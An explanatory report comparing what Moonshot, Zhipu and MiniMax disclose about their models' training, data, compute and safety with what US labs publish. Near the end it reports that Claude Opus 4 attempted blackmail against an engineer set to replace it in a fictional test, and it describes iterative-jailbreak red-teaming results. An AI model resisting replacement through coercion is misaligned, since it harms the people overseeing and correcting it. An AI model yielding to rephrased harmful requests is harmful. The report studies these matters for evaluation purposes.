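# Technical reports from Moonshot, Zhipu and MiniMax: what they disclose compared with US labs

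## What can a lab disclose about a model, and what are the four reports?

Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI (Z.ai) and MiniMax are Chinese companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI coding assistants. This report covers four of their technical reports, each about the model of the same name: Moonshot's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) and *Kimi K2* (2025), MiniMax's *MiniMax-M1* (2025) and Zhipu's *GLM-4.5* (2025). A technical report is a developer's own paper on how it built a model and how the model scores on tests. US labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic more often publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards but usually includes little about training.

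A lab can disclose a lot about one subject and nothing about another, so a single ranking from open to closed isn't enough. Moonshot, for example, published the equations behind Kimi k1.5's training but never gave the model's size. Readers need a rough idea of how labs make these models to understand what such a choice reveals and withholds.

### How a lab trains a model

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. These strengths are the model's weights, or parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a process in which an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who has that file and enough hardware can run the model.

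Pre-training is the first and longest stage. The model receives text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and a fair amount of reasoning. The result is a base model, which continues text well but is unreliable at answering questions.

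Everything after that is called post-training. It generally begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the lab trains the model further on examples of good answers. This step uses far less data than the training before it. For Kimi k1.5, Moonshot used about a million text examples and another million that combined text with images. Some examples include a chain of thought, the working that leads to an answer, so that the model already tends to reason at length when the next stage begins.

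In that next stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, some procedure scores them, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. In *Kimi k1.5*, a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. For a programming problem, test cases determine whether the answer is correct; for a free-form answer, a second model judges whether it matches the reference solution. The training algorithm then compares each score with the average for the same problem. If the model gets two of eight attempts right, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts for +0.75 and each wrong one for −0.25. The weights move towards the two successes and, less strongly, away from each of the six failures. If all eight attempts succeed, or all eight fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the scores. A lab therefore needs problems of the right difficulty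 as much as a good formula, and it can publish the formula without publishing the problems.

RL has also driven much of the recent progress. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came mostly from bigger models and more data. A company that explains its RL is therefore disclosing something its competitors want to know.

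Labs don't always follow this sequence exactly. Zhipu added a stage it calls mid-training between pre-training and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trained on whole code repositories, long documents, and questions from webpages and books for which a reasoning model had written out the working. MiniMax built M1 from an earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, and continued pre-training it on another 7.5 trillion tokens before fine-tuning and RL.

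Every one of these stages relies on an optimizer. At each step the training software computes a gradient, which indicates for each parameter which way to change it, and how strongly, in order to reduce the error. The optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into actual changes. AdamW, for years the standard choice, tracks the recent gradients of each parameter separately and gives each one its own step size. Muon, which dates from 2024, treats a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the proposed change, so that a few strong directions do not drown out the others. In the version in *Kimi K2*, the step is

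W(new) = W(old) − η × (O + λ × W(old))

where W is the weight matrix and O the evened-out average of its recent gradients. The learning rate η sets the size of the step, and the weight decay λ shrinks the weights slightly each time so that they do not grow without limit. The name of an optimizer is not worth much without such settings. Too high a learning rate can ruin a run that costs millions of dollars, and too low a rate wastes it.

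The reports give two sizes for each model because the models use a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. In an ordinary, "dense" network, every token passes through all the parameters. An MoE model has layers with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 has 384 experts in each such layer. The router selects eight of them for each token, and one additional shared expert processes every token. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters in total, but only about 32 billion of them, or roughly 3%, are active for each token. The total determines how much memory the model needs, while the active count largely determines how much computation each token requires.

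An outsider can also use the active parameter count and the number of training tokens to estimate the computation used for pre-training, which the lab may not have meant to publish. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is rough and leaves out failed runs, experiments and post-training. Still, a lab that publishes both numbers has more or less disclosed the scale of its main training run, even if it doesn't mention its computing budget.

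### What a lab can publish

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), a classification scheme from the Linux Foundation, distinguishes completeness, which is how many of a model's components the developer releases, from openness, which is whether the licences on them are permissive. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists components that include datasets, the code for data preparation, training and testing, and a research paper. The weights are only one component among many. Zhipu calls GLM-4.5 "open-source", as companies often do when they release a model's weights, but "open weights" is more exact, because anyone can download the weights while the training data and code may still be secret.

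But in a comparison of Chinese reports with American system cards, the purpose of a disclosure matters more than the number of components disclosed. Some information helps other people learn or repeat a method. Other information helps outsiders judge the model by showing whether it is dangerous, whose writing it was trained on, and who uses it and for what. An engineer at a rival company wants the first kind, while a regulator, or a novelist who suspects her books are in the training data, mostly wants the second. A lab that discloses one kind well won't necessarily disclose the other well.

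*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the best-known attempt to measure transparency, focuses heavily on the second kind. It scores companies out of 100 on a hundred indicators. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Thirty cover the model itself, including its risks and whether its weights are open, and 36 "downstream" indicators cover its use. The index includes 13 companies, among them China's Alibaba and DeepSeek, but not Moonshot, Zhipu or MiniMax.

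Even if they had, the scores would have missed much of what makes the four reports interesting. Only three of the hundred indicators cover training methods: whether the developer names the stages of training, whether it describes the objective of each, and whether it releases code. None covers the optimizer. Twelve deal with how the developer acquired its data. That balance is sensible for an index about corporate accountability, but ten pages of RL equations would add almost nothing to a lab's score.

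So the comparison needs a list that gives methods their due without dropping the questions about risk and data. Nine items will do:

| Item | What a full disclosure would contain | Who gains most from it |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, experts, total and active parameters | Other developers |
| Optimizer and settings | The update rule, learning rate, batch size, weight decay | Other developers |
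| RL algorithm | The formula that turns scores into changes, with its constants | Other developers |
| RL data | The problems, their origin and the method of scoring | Mainly other developers |
| Pre-training data | Sources, amounts, proportions and filters | Both developers and outside judges |
| Compute | Type and number of chips, running time, cost or energy | Both |
| Code | Software to train, run and test the model | Mainly other developers |
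| Weights | Parameters that anyone can download | Both |
| Safety tests | The risks the lab tested for, its methods and the results | Outside judges |

Labs can disclose almost all of these in part, and pre-training data is the clearest example. A lab can explain in detail how it filters web pages without naming any sources. That helps anyone building a similar filter, but it doesn't tell copyright holders whether their work was used. Developers can also benefit from an incomplete recipe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so very few readers will ever follow a whole recipe. Instead, they take a part, such as an optimizer or a way of scoring answers, and try it in their own models.

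Open weights let outsiders run their own safety tests, which a closed lab's system card does not let them do. But a lab cannot recall weights after releasing them, and users can remove safeguards more easily than they could on a company's own servers. If anything, this makes a lab's own tests before release more important for an open model than for a closed one.

The developer also chose all of this information. Outsiders who have the weights can rerun most of the benchmarks, but they mostly have to trust the company's account of its data or costs, in a technical report as much as in a system card.

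### The three companies and their reports

Moonshot AI, in Beijing, makes the Kimi chatbot and the models behind it. Kimi k1.5 was its reasoning model for text and images. K2, which followed six months later, was a much-publicised text model for agentic work, in which a model uses software tools over many steps. Zhipu AI, also in Beijing, grew out of research at Tsinghua University, which is listed with the company on the GLM-4.5 report. GLM-4.5 was Zhipu's first MoE model and can answer quickly or use a slower reasoning mode. MiniMax, in Shanghai, built M1 as a reasoning model for very long inputs, up to a million tokens. M1 is free to download, and MiniMax also sells access to its models.

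| Report | Date | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi k1.5* (Moonshot) | January 2025 | No figure | No figure | No figure | No |
| *MiniMax-M1* (MiniMax) | June 2025 | 456 billion | 45.9 billion | 7.5 trillion, on top of MiniMax-Text-01 | Yes |
| *Kimi K2* (Moonshot) | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | Yes |
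| *GLM-4.5* (Zhipu) | August 2025 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 23 trillion | Yes |

The token counts don't all cover the same stages of training. MiniMax's 7.5 trillion covers only the additional pre-training, so M1 was trained on far more text than the table shows. Zhipu's 23 trillion spans several stages. The parameter counts also differ slightly. Zhipu leaves out the word embeddings and the output layer, and Moonshot lists 32.6 billion active parameters for K2 in its more detailed table but 32 billion in its summary.

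The empty row for Kimi k1.5 is surprising because the report is otherwise detailed. It gives the learning rates for fine-tuning, the number of fine-tuning examples in each category and the exact length of text the model can process (131,072 tokens). Moonshot withheld the weights but promised a "comprehensive disclosure" of its data methods because, it said, many open models came without one. Yet the report gives neither a parameter count nor a total for pre-training tokens, so the rule of thumb that works for K2 can't be applied.

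Newer models have since succeeded all four. *IQuest-Q1* (October 2026), a paper on coding agents, cites Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5 among current work. The 2025 reports devote much of their space to benchmark wins that are now mostly of historical interest. The reports matter here as evidence of what three companies were willing to disclose under heavy competition.

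## What do the reports reveal about optimizers and reinforcement learning?

Moonshot's main disclosure about pre-training in *Kimi K2* is MuonClip, a version of the Muon optimizer with a safeguard against a particular failure in attention, the part of a language model that relates tokens to one another. The model computes a query vector and a key vector for each token, and multiplying one token's query by another's key gives a score. The higher the score, the more the first token draws on the second. Many units called heads do this calculation in parallel, each with its own query and key weights.

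These scores can grow out of control with Muon. When Moonshot trained a trial model (53 billion parameters, 9 billion active) with plain Muon, the largest scores soon passed 1,000. Scores that large usually make training unstable. The model's prediction error jumps, and sometimes the run never recovers. Moonshot saw this less often with AdamW. It hypothesizes that Muon's evened-out updates are more likely to reinforce directions that are already strong in the weights. Because each score multiplies a query by a key, growth in one weight matrix compounds growth in the other.

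Moonshot rejected two existing remedies. Capping the attention scores still lets the underlying queries and keys grow. Query-key normalization, which rescales every query and key to a standard size, doesn't fit K2's attention design because the model never builds the full keys during inference.

Moonshot's own remedy, QK-Clip, shrinks the weights instead. After each training step, it finds the largest score S that each head produced. If S is above a threshold τ, which Moonshot set at 100, it computes γ = τ/S and multiplies that head's query weights and key weights by √γ each. If S is 400, for example, then γ = 100/400 = 0.25 and √γ = 0.5. Halving both the query and the key cuts their product to a quarter, so the score returns to 100. In K2, all heads share the part of the key that encodes a token's position, so QK-Clip doesn't change that part and multiplies the matching part of the query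 by γ rather than √γ.

K2's pre-training then ran without any spikes in its error. During the first 70,000 steps, 12.7% of the heads triggered the clip at least once, and after that none did. Moonshot also trained two small models, one with plain Muon and one with a much stricter threshold of 30, and found almost no difference between them. So the clip seems harmless, at least at small scale. It is harder to tell whether K2 needed it, and anyone is unlikely to train a second trillion-parameter model to find out. Moonshot reports that scores in the 53-billion-parameter trial passed 1,000, which is a warning sign, but it doesn't report that the trial failed.

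### The same optimizer at Zhipu, and a different one at MiniMax

Zhipu also trained GLM-4.5 with Muon. Its attention design does allow query-key normalization, so it used that to keep the scores in range. It left the normalization out of GLM-4.5-Air, a smaller sister model, without explaining why. The settings in *GLM-4.5* are slightly more complete than Moonshot's:

| Setting | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
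|---|---|---|
| Peak learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.00025 |
| Schedule | Constant for 10 trillion tokens, then falling to 0.00002 | Falling along a cosine curve to 0.000025 |
| Momentum (weight given to past gradients) | No figure | 0.95 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Batch size | 67 million tokens | 16 million tokens, rising to 64 million |
| Control on attention scores | QK-Clip, τ = 100 | Query-key normalization |

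Moonshot and Zhipu disagree about the learning-rate schedule. Moonshot trained K2 with a warmup-stable-decay schedule, which holds the learning rate steady for most of the run and lowers it near the end. In Zhipu's early experiments, models trained this way did worse on SimpleQA and MMLU, two tests of general knowledge, so Zhipu lowered the rate continuously instead. It published no scores from those experiments. K2 beat every open base model that Moonshot compared it with on both tests, but it is also much larger than most of them. Its scores therefore don't show which schedule is better, and a third lab would have to run the experiment itself to find out.

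MiniMax used AdamW for its RL, and *MiniMax-M1* reports that training could fail to converge with the default settings of VeRL, a software library for RL. AdamW divides the average of a parameter's recent gradients by a measure of their typical size, and it adds a tiny constant, epsilon, to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero. A common default is 10⁻⁸, which is normally negligible, but most of M1's gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴. For a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴, the default epsilon shrinks the step to about a millionth of its intended size. MiniMax set epsilon to 10⁻¹⁵, which leaves such a step at about 90% of full size. It also shortened the period over which AdamW measures typical size, because gradients from one step to the next had little in common.

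### Moonshot's reinforcement learning

The formula in *Kimi k1.5*, which Moonshot reused for K2, determines how far each score moves the model. For each answer, the training algorithm tries to reduce

loss = (r − r̄ − τ × log(P(new) / P(old)))²

where r is the answer's score and r̄ the average score for the same problem. P(old) is the answer's probability under the model that wrote it, and P(new) its probability under the updated model. This τ has nothing to do with the threshold in QK-Clip. It controls how far the new model may drift from the old one.

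With two successes in eight attempts, as in the earlier example, r̄ is 0.25. If τ is 1, the loss for a correct answer is zero when the logarithm equals 0.75, which means the answer has become about 2.1 times as likely. For a wrong answer, the loss is zero at −0.25, when the answer has become about 0.78 times as likely. A larger τ makes both of these changes smaller. Moonshot derived the formula from a standard objective but replaced a more complicated term with the plain average r̄ because that worked well in practice. The substitution is exact only when τ is very large.

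Moonshot also explains why it left out a value network, which many RL systems use to rate unfinished answers. It suspected that such a network would penalise every wrong turn, even though a model can learn something useful by taking a wrong turn and recovering. Moonshot still penalised wrong final answers. In a comparison with ReST, which learns only from the best answers, Moonshot's method needed fewer samples to reach the same accuracy.

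RL tends to make answers longer, and longer answers take more compute. Moonshot therefore added a length reward, which ranges from +0.5 for the shortest attempt at a problem to −0.5 for the longest. Correct answers always receive this reward, while wrong answers receive it only when it is negative. If the attempts run from 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens gains 0.25, a wrong one of the same length gains nothing, and any answer of 10,000 tokens loses 0.5. Because the penalty could slow early learning, Moonshot applied it only after an initial phase of training.

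Long answers can also leave hardware idle, because a whole batch may have to wait for the slowest one. Moonshot's solution was the partial rollout, in which each answer gets up to a fixed number of tokens per round. If an answer isn't finished, the system saves it and continues it in the next round.

If a model can guess the answer to a question, RL may reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. To avoid this, Moonshot dropped multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions. It also asked a model to answer the remaining general questions without any reasoning, and removed those it got right within eight tries. Zhipu's RL for science, by contrast, worked best with expert-verified multiple-choice questions alone. But Zhipu compared them with data of mixed quality and measured the result on GPQA-Diamond, which is itself a multiple-choice test, so the experiment is better evidence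 for checking questions carefully than for making them multiple-choice.

For K2, Moonshot extended RL to tasks without a right answer, such as creative writing. K2 compares its own answers in pairs against written rubrics, and the resulting ranking provides the reward. To keep these judgments accurate, Moonshot continually retrains K2 as a judge on problems whose answers software can check. The report includes some of the rubrics, such as one that forbids opening with praise for the user's question and another that forbids explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot also acknowledges that the rubrics penalise hedging, so K2 may sound more certain than it should.

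Moonshot also made two smaller changes. It gave each type of task a token budget, then cut off and penalised answers that exceeded it. It also started training with a high sampling temperature, which sets how random the model's choices are, so that the model would explore, and lowered it later. Zhipu did nearly the reverse with GLM-4.5, raising the temperature whenever rewards levelled off. It chose the highest temperature that reduced performance on a validation test by no more than 1%. Moonshot published no experiment on its temperature schedule, so it is hard to say whether the two methods conflict or suit different models.

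### MiniMax's CISPO

MiniMax changed how much each token contributes to a training update. An RL system generates a large batch of answers and then makes several updates from it, 16 in M1's case. After the first update, the model differs slightly from the one that generated the answers. Algorithms correct for this with a ratio r, the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. (This r is not the score in Moonshot's formula.) PPO, a standard RL algorithm from 2017, and GRPO, DeepSeek's simpler variant, limit the ratio. Once a token in a good answer has r above a cap of 1 + ε, it stops contributing to the update.

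MiniMax found that this rule silenced the wrong tokens. Words such as "Wait", "However" and "Recheck" often mark the point where a chain of thought turns back to check itself. They were rare in the base model's writing, so even a small rise in probability produced a large ratio. MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, instead maximises the average over all tokens of

min(r, 1 + ε) × A × log P(token)

where A measures how far the whole answer scored above or below its group. The algorithm treats the first factor as a fixed number. The cap can therefore limit a token's influence, but it can't remove it.

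Suppose the word "Wait" appears in a correct answer with A = 1, and the first update raises its probability from 1% to 3%, so that r is 3. With a typical PPO cap of 1.2, the token's term in the formula is fixed at 1.2 while r stays above the cap, so its gradient is zero and it contributes nothing to later updates. Under CISPO with a cap of 2, the token still contributes a gradient that raises its probability, with a weight of 2 instead of 3. MiniMax concedes that CISPO's cap slightly biases the gradient, and it doesn't give the cap it used for M1.

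To test CISPO, MiniMax trained Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba model that anyone can download, with three algorithms on the same mathematical problems. CISPO matched the score of DAPO, a variant of GRPO with a higher cap, in half as many training steps. The comparison is fair, but CISPO's inventors ran it themselves, and it covers only one base model and one competition, the AIME 2024.

MiniMax is unusually frank about what went wrong in M1's training run. At first the rewards wouldn't rise. The software that generated answers and the software that trained on them were assigning different probabilities to the same tokens, although in theory they should agree exactly. MiniMax checked the model layer by layer and traced most of the error to the output layer. Computing that layer with 32-bit numbers raised the correlation between the two sets of probabilities from about 0.9 to 0.99, and the rewards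 began to rise.

In another failure, the ends of long answers became garbled when MiniMax raised the maximum answer length from 40,000 tokens to 80,000. Wrong answers were getting longer faster than right ones, so the last part of the window received mostly negative updates. MiniMax changed how it averaged the loss, tightened the limits on updates, and cut off any answer once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself.

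### Zhipu's experts

Zhipu first trained separate expert models for reasoning, agentic tasks and general chat, each with its own fine-tuning and RL. It then trained a single model on millions of the experts' answers, a process known as distillation. For agentic tasks, when RL stopped helping, Zhipu replaced the original fine-tuning examples with the improved model's answers, fine-tuned again and resumed RL on harder problems.

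Zhipu trained the reasoning expert with GRPO and a two-stage curriculum, starting with problems of moderate difficulty. When progress slowed, it switched to problems that the model failed in all of eight attempts but solved at least once in 512. Accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising, while it levelled off for a model trained only on moderate problems. For code, Zhipu weighted every token equally in the loss, instead of every answer as is usual, and training converged faster.

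Zhipu also tried lengthening answers in stages, as MiniMax did, but this worked less well than training at 64,000 tokens from the start. Its model had already learned to write answers of that length during fine-tuning, and the shorter stages made it lose that ability. The two reports don't strictly contradict each other, since MiniMax started with a model already trained with RL at 40,000 tokens, but a team that read only one of them might choose the wrong method.

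All of Zhipu's comparison curves for reasoning come from a smaller experimental model. The company's printed formula for agentic RL omits the term with the model's own probabilities. The rest of the formula averages the differences between each score and the group's mean, which always gives zero, so nobody could train a model with it. A specialist would probably guess the missing term.

### Could another team repeat the recipes?

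| Report | Well documented | Experiments | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kimi k1.5* | RL loss, length reward, filter for guessable questions | Curriculum, penalty for wrong answers, model size against answer length | τ, attempts per problem, weight of the length reward |
| *Kimi K2* | QK-Clip, learning rates, batch size | Effect of QK-Clip on small models | Momentum, RL constants, any test of the RL additions |
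| *MiniMax-M1* | CISPO, AdamW constants, failures and remedies | CISPO against GRPO and DAPO | CISPO's cap |
| *GLM-4.5* | Muon settings, curriculum, RL software | Curriculum, answer length, loss for code, data quality | A term in the agentic formula, scores behind the choice of schedule |

No team could rebuild any of these models from its report, if only because the labs withheld most of their RL problems. But a competent engineer could try MuonClip or CISPO without help from the inventors, because Moonshot's pseudocode for MuonClip takes 18 lines and CISPO replaces one formula with another. K2's self-judging system would be much harder to copy, because it depends on private preference data and on rubrics that Moonshot's annotators wrote for particular tasks.

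Released code fills some of the gaps. Zhipu released Slime, the framework it used for RL, and Moonshot released the tool that copies new weights from the training software to the software that generates answers. MiniMax's accounts of failure may be as useful as either release, because an undiagnosed numerical mismatch can stop a project, while a team can work out a formula's missing constants with some tuning.

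### Later tests by other researchers

The most thorough outside test is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), by a group with several members at Meta. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare RL methods, mostly on mathematics with an 8-billion-parameter model. For each method, they fitted a curve to the early part of a run to estimate the method's ceiling, the success rate it would approach with unlimited computation. They then combined the best choices into their own recipe, ScaleRL.

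ScaleRL includes two of MiniMax's ideas, CISPO and the 32-bit output layer. Adding the 32-bit layer to a baseline raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, more than the differences of about 0.02 that can arise by chance. MiniMax had not seen the numerical problem in smaller models of ordinary design, so the fix proved more widely useful than the company had reason to expect. CISPO and GSPO, a competing method, both reached clearly higher ceilings than DAPO.

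CISPO's advantage over DAPO shrank inside the complete recipe. When Khatri and colleagues swapped DAPO back in and changed nothing else, the performance ceiling was about the same, though CISPO still learned more efficiently and was less sensitive to the choice of cap. The 32-bit layer also made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the complete recipe, but it did help a larger MoE model. MiniMax's claim about speed has therefore held up well. The evidence that CISPO leads to a better final model is weaker, because other improvements can apparently make up for its absence.

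The results are mixed for Moonshot's and Zhipu's RL methods. Allowing longer answers slowed training at first but raised the performance ceiling, which fits Moonshot's emphasis on length in k1.5. Length penalties mainly affected efficiency. Instead of using one, ScaleRL interrupts long answers and prompts the model to finish. Khatri and colleagues say curricula also mainly affect efficiency, but in one of their experiments, dropping problems that the model already solved at least 90% of the time raised the ceiling.

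Muon has worked less well in RL. In *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters on simulated household tasks. In one comparison using the smallest model, Muon at a high learning rate raised the success rate late in training from 0.29 to 0.55. But its steps were about 3.5 times as large as AdamW's, and the gain disappeared when the researchers matched the step sizes. For one of the 3-billion-parameter models, AdamW with a better learning rate did nearly as well as Muon.

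This matters for K2 because Moonshot also used Muon in RL, and MuonClip scales its steps to match AdamW's. Ruan and colleagues found no benefit under roughly those conditions. But Moonshot had another reason to use Muon in RL: in its earlier experiments, models pre-trained with Muon did best when fine-tuning also used it. The household-task experiments didn't test such models, since they started from Qwen2.5 models, which Alibaba released before Muon existed. Two other 2026 studies that Ruan and colleagues cite also found that keeping the pre-training optimizer for supervised fine-tuning worked better than switching. Neither the Meta-affiliated group nor Ruan's team tested QK-Clip, so the case for it still rests on Moonshot's own runs.

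## What do they say about data, compute and safety, and what do US labs say?

Zhipu lists webpages, social media, books, papers and code repositories as the sources of GLM-4.5's pre-training text. None of the three companies says much more than that about where its data came from. Zhipu doesn't say which books or which social media, but it names one public dataset, FineWeb-2, a collection of multilingual web text. In *Kimi K2*, Moonshot sorts its 15.5 trillion tokens into web text, code, mathematics and knowledge but gives no proportions, and it refers readers to *Kimi k1.5* for most of the filtering. MiniMax gives one proportion, saying that it raised the combined share of science, code, books and reasoning-related text to 70% for M1's additional pre-training.

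The labs explain much more about filtering. *GLM-4.5* describes how Zhipu sorted crawled webpages by quality score, discarded the lowest group and used the highest more than three times. Zhipu then found that many high-scoring pages were near-copies generated from templates, which its usual method of removing duplicates had missed, so it also compared pages by meaning. An engineer could apply that lesson straight away. The report discloses that the training data contains books but not which ones, so a novelist can't tell from it whether hers were used.

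### Rewritten text and RL problems

Moonshot's most specific disclosure about data is an experiment on rewriting. High-quality text is scarce, and a model that sees the same text too many times starts to fit its exact wording instead of learning more from it. Moonshot therefore had a language model rewrite factual passages in different styles and from different perspectives. The software rewrote long documents piece by piece, with the earlier pieces in view, and then compared the meaning of each new version with the original. To test the method, Moonshot trained an early version of K2 in three ways and measured its accuracy on SimpleQA:

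| Training text | Passes over the text | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.76% |
| One rewritten version | 10 | 27.39% |
| Ten rewritten versions | 1 | 28.94% |

The model trained on roughly the same amount of text each time, and Moonshot credits the variety for the improvement. But a single rewritten version, repeated ten times, produced 3.6 of the 5.2 points gained, so perhaps the rewritten text was also clearer than the original. In K2's actual training, Moonshot rewrote each body of text at most twice, and it doesn't say what share of the 15.5 trillion tokens a model wrote. Rewriting probably also makes it harder for outsiders to find out whether a particular work is in the data, because the model may never have trained on the author's own sentences.

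MiniMax took the opposite approach in M1's additional pre-training, extracting questions and answers from webpages, forums and textbooks and strictly avoiding synthetic ones. Neither company published a comparison that would show which approach is better.

*MiniMax-M1* has the fullest account of RL problems. MiniMax began with hundreds of thousands of competition-level maths problems. It removed duplicates, proofs, true/false questions and anything that overlapped with common benchmarks, then had a strong model try each remaining problem ten times. It dropped the problems that this model never solved and those it solved at least nine times, which left nearly 50,000. MiniMax's other RL data consisted of:

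- about 53,000 logic puzzles of 41 kinds, which its own software generated
- 30,000 programming problems from public websites
- several thousand software tasks from GitHub
- 25,000 general problems, from science questions to creative writing

The total is only about 160,000 problems. Another team could assemble a similar set from this description, though not the same one.

Zhipu reports that scores in maths and science improved by 2% to 4% when it discarded the half of its fine-tuning prompts with the shortest answers.

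The European Open Source AI Index, a database supported by the Dutch Research Council, checks models component by component. Its *Kimi K2* entry, from December 2025, links to the weights of the base model and of K2 Thinking, a later version. According to the entry, Moonshot's repository contains code for some parts of training, such as MuonClip, but not for the whole pipeline. The entry lists no training data and no datasheet, the standard document that describes a dataset.

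### Compute

MiniMax disclosed the cost of one part of M1's training. The full RL run took three weeks on 512 Nvidia H800 chips, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 GPU-hours at about $2.07 per hour.

That price covers only RL. Before that, MiniMax trained the model on another 7.5 trillion tokens, which by the rule of thumb took 6 × 45.9 billion × 7.5 trillion, or about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. An H800 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If the chips sustained 40% of that, a plausible but assumed figure, this stage took about 1.4 million GPU-hours and would have cost about $3 million at the same rate. The $534,700 would be about 15% of the total for the two stages. That total excludes the original training of MiniMax-Text-01, experiments, failed runs and salaries.

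Moonshot also trained K2 on H800s. It describes the memory and network connections of its machines but doesn't say how many chips it used or for how long. Its software can run on any multiple of 32 machines with eight chips each, so the cluster had at least 256 chips. On the same assumption of 40%, K2's pre-training would have taken about 2 million GPU-hours, or most of a year on 256 chips. Moonshot released K2 six months after Kimi k1.5, so it almost certainly used a much larger cluster.

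Zhipu names no chip and gives no hours, but its parameter and token counts still allow an estimate.

| Model | Chips | GPU-hours | Pre-training operations (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M1 | 512 H800s for RL | About 258,000, RL only | 2.1 × 10²⁴ for the additional 7.5 trillion tokens |
| Kimi K2 | H800s, no number | No figure | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-4.5 | No figure | No figure | 4.4 × 10²⁴ |

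GLM-4.5 apparently took almost 50% more computation to train than K2, although K2 has nearly three times as many total parameters. Both models have 32 billion active parameters, but Zhipu trained on more tokens. These estimates could easily be off by a fifth or so, since the rule ignores some of attention's computation.

### Safety tests

Moonshot tested K2's safety with hostile prompts, and Zhipu tested GLM-4.5's with multiple-choice questions. MiniMax evaluated M1 in eight areas, including mathematics and factual accuracy, but not safety. Moonshot's benchmarks for Kimi k1.5 don't include a safety test either.

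For K2, Moonshot used a tool called Promptfoo to generate the prompts, and people reviewed the answers. It compared K2 with three other Chinese open-weight models. The prompts made harmful requests plainly at first and then used various tricks. One trick, the iterative jailbreak, keeps rewording a request until the model gives in. Asked plainly for help with crimes, K2 passed every case. Under the iterative jailbreak, the models passed these shares of cases:

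| Category | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | 92% | 67% | 73% | 75% |
| Crime | 58% | 21% | 26% | 53% |
| Misinformation | 64% | 54% | 84% | 70% |
| Privacy | 77% | 100% | 93% | 97% |
| Security | 44% | 61% | 44% | 78% |

K2 did best of the four models on harmful content and crime, worst on privacy, and tied for worst on security. To its credit, Moonshot published all of these results, but it comments only on the one for harmful content.

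The test was also small. For each topic and type of attack, Moonshot generated three prompts in English and, where the tool allowed it, three in Chinese. Chemical and biological weapons were a single topic, so they got at most six prompts per type of attack, and Moonshot doesn't report those results separately. More importantly, the test measures only whether K2 refuses, not how much it could help someone who got past the refusals, and users who download the weights can train the refusals away.

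Zhipu tested GLM-4.5 on SafetyBench, a set of 11,435 multiple-choice questions in English and Chinese on subjects such as ethics, mental health and illegal activities. GLM-4.5 scored 89.9%, close to K2 (90.5%) and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 (89.7%). Zhipu acknowledges that GLM-4.5 was weakest on unfairness and bias, where it scored 77.4%.

A high SafetyBench score is weak evidence that a model is safe in use. DeepSeek-V3 chose the right answer to 90.7% of the SafetyBench questions on illegal activities, but in Moonshot's test it withstood only 21% of the iterative jailbreaks about crime. A model can evidently pick the safe answer from a list and still give a dangerous one when a user tries to jailbreak it.

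### What closed US labs publish

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, a few weeks before *MiniMax-M1* came out. The card is more than a hundred pages long, and most of it is about risk. Anthropic tested whether the models could help someone make biological weapons, and it released Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that Opus 4 could. It also reported that Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it in a fictional scenario, and that Apollo Research, an outside testing group, advised against releasing an early version. None of the four Chinese reports contains anything comparable.

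But the card gives no parameter count, optimizer, RL formula or amount of compute. It lists types of training data, such as public webpages, third-party material and conversations from users who agreed to their use. A copyright holder would learn about as little from this list as from Zhipu's.

Other closed labs follow a similar pattern. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that companies tend to publish tests of their models' abilities and risks, but rarely in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Only some let outside evaluators test a model before its release. Training data and compute were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the summary of the same assessment, adds that Google, OpenAI, Amazon and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. Moonshot, Zhipu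 and MiniMax published this information for K2, GLM-4.5 and M1.

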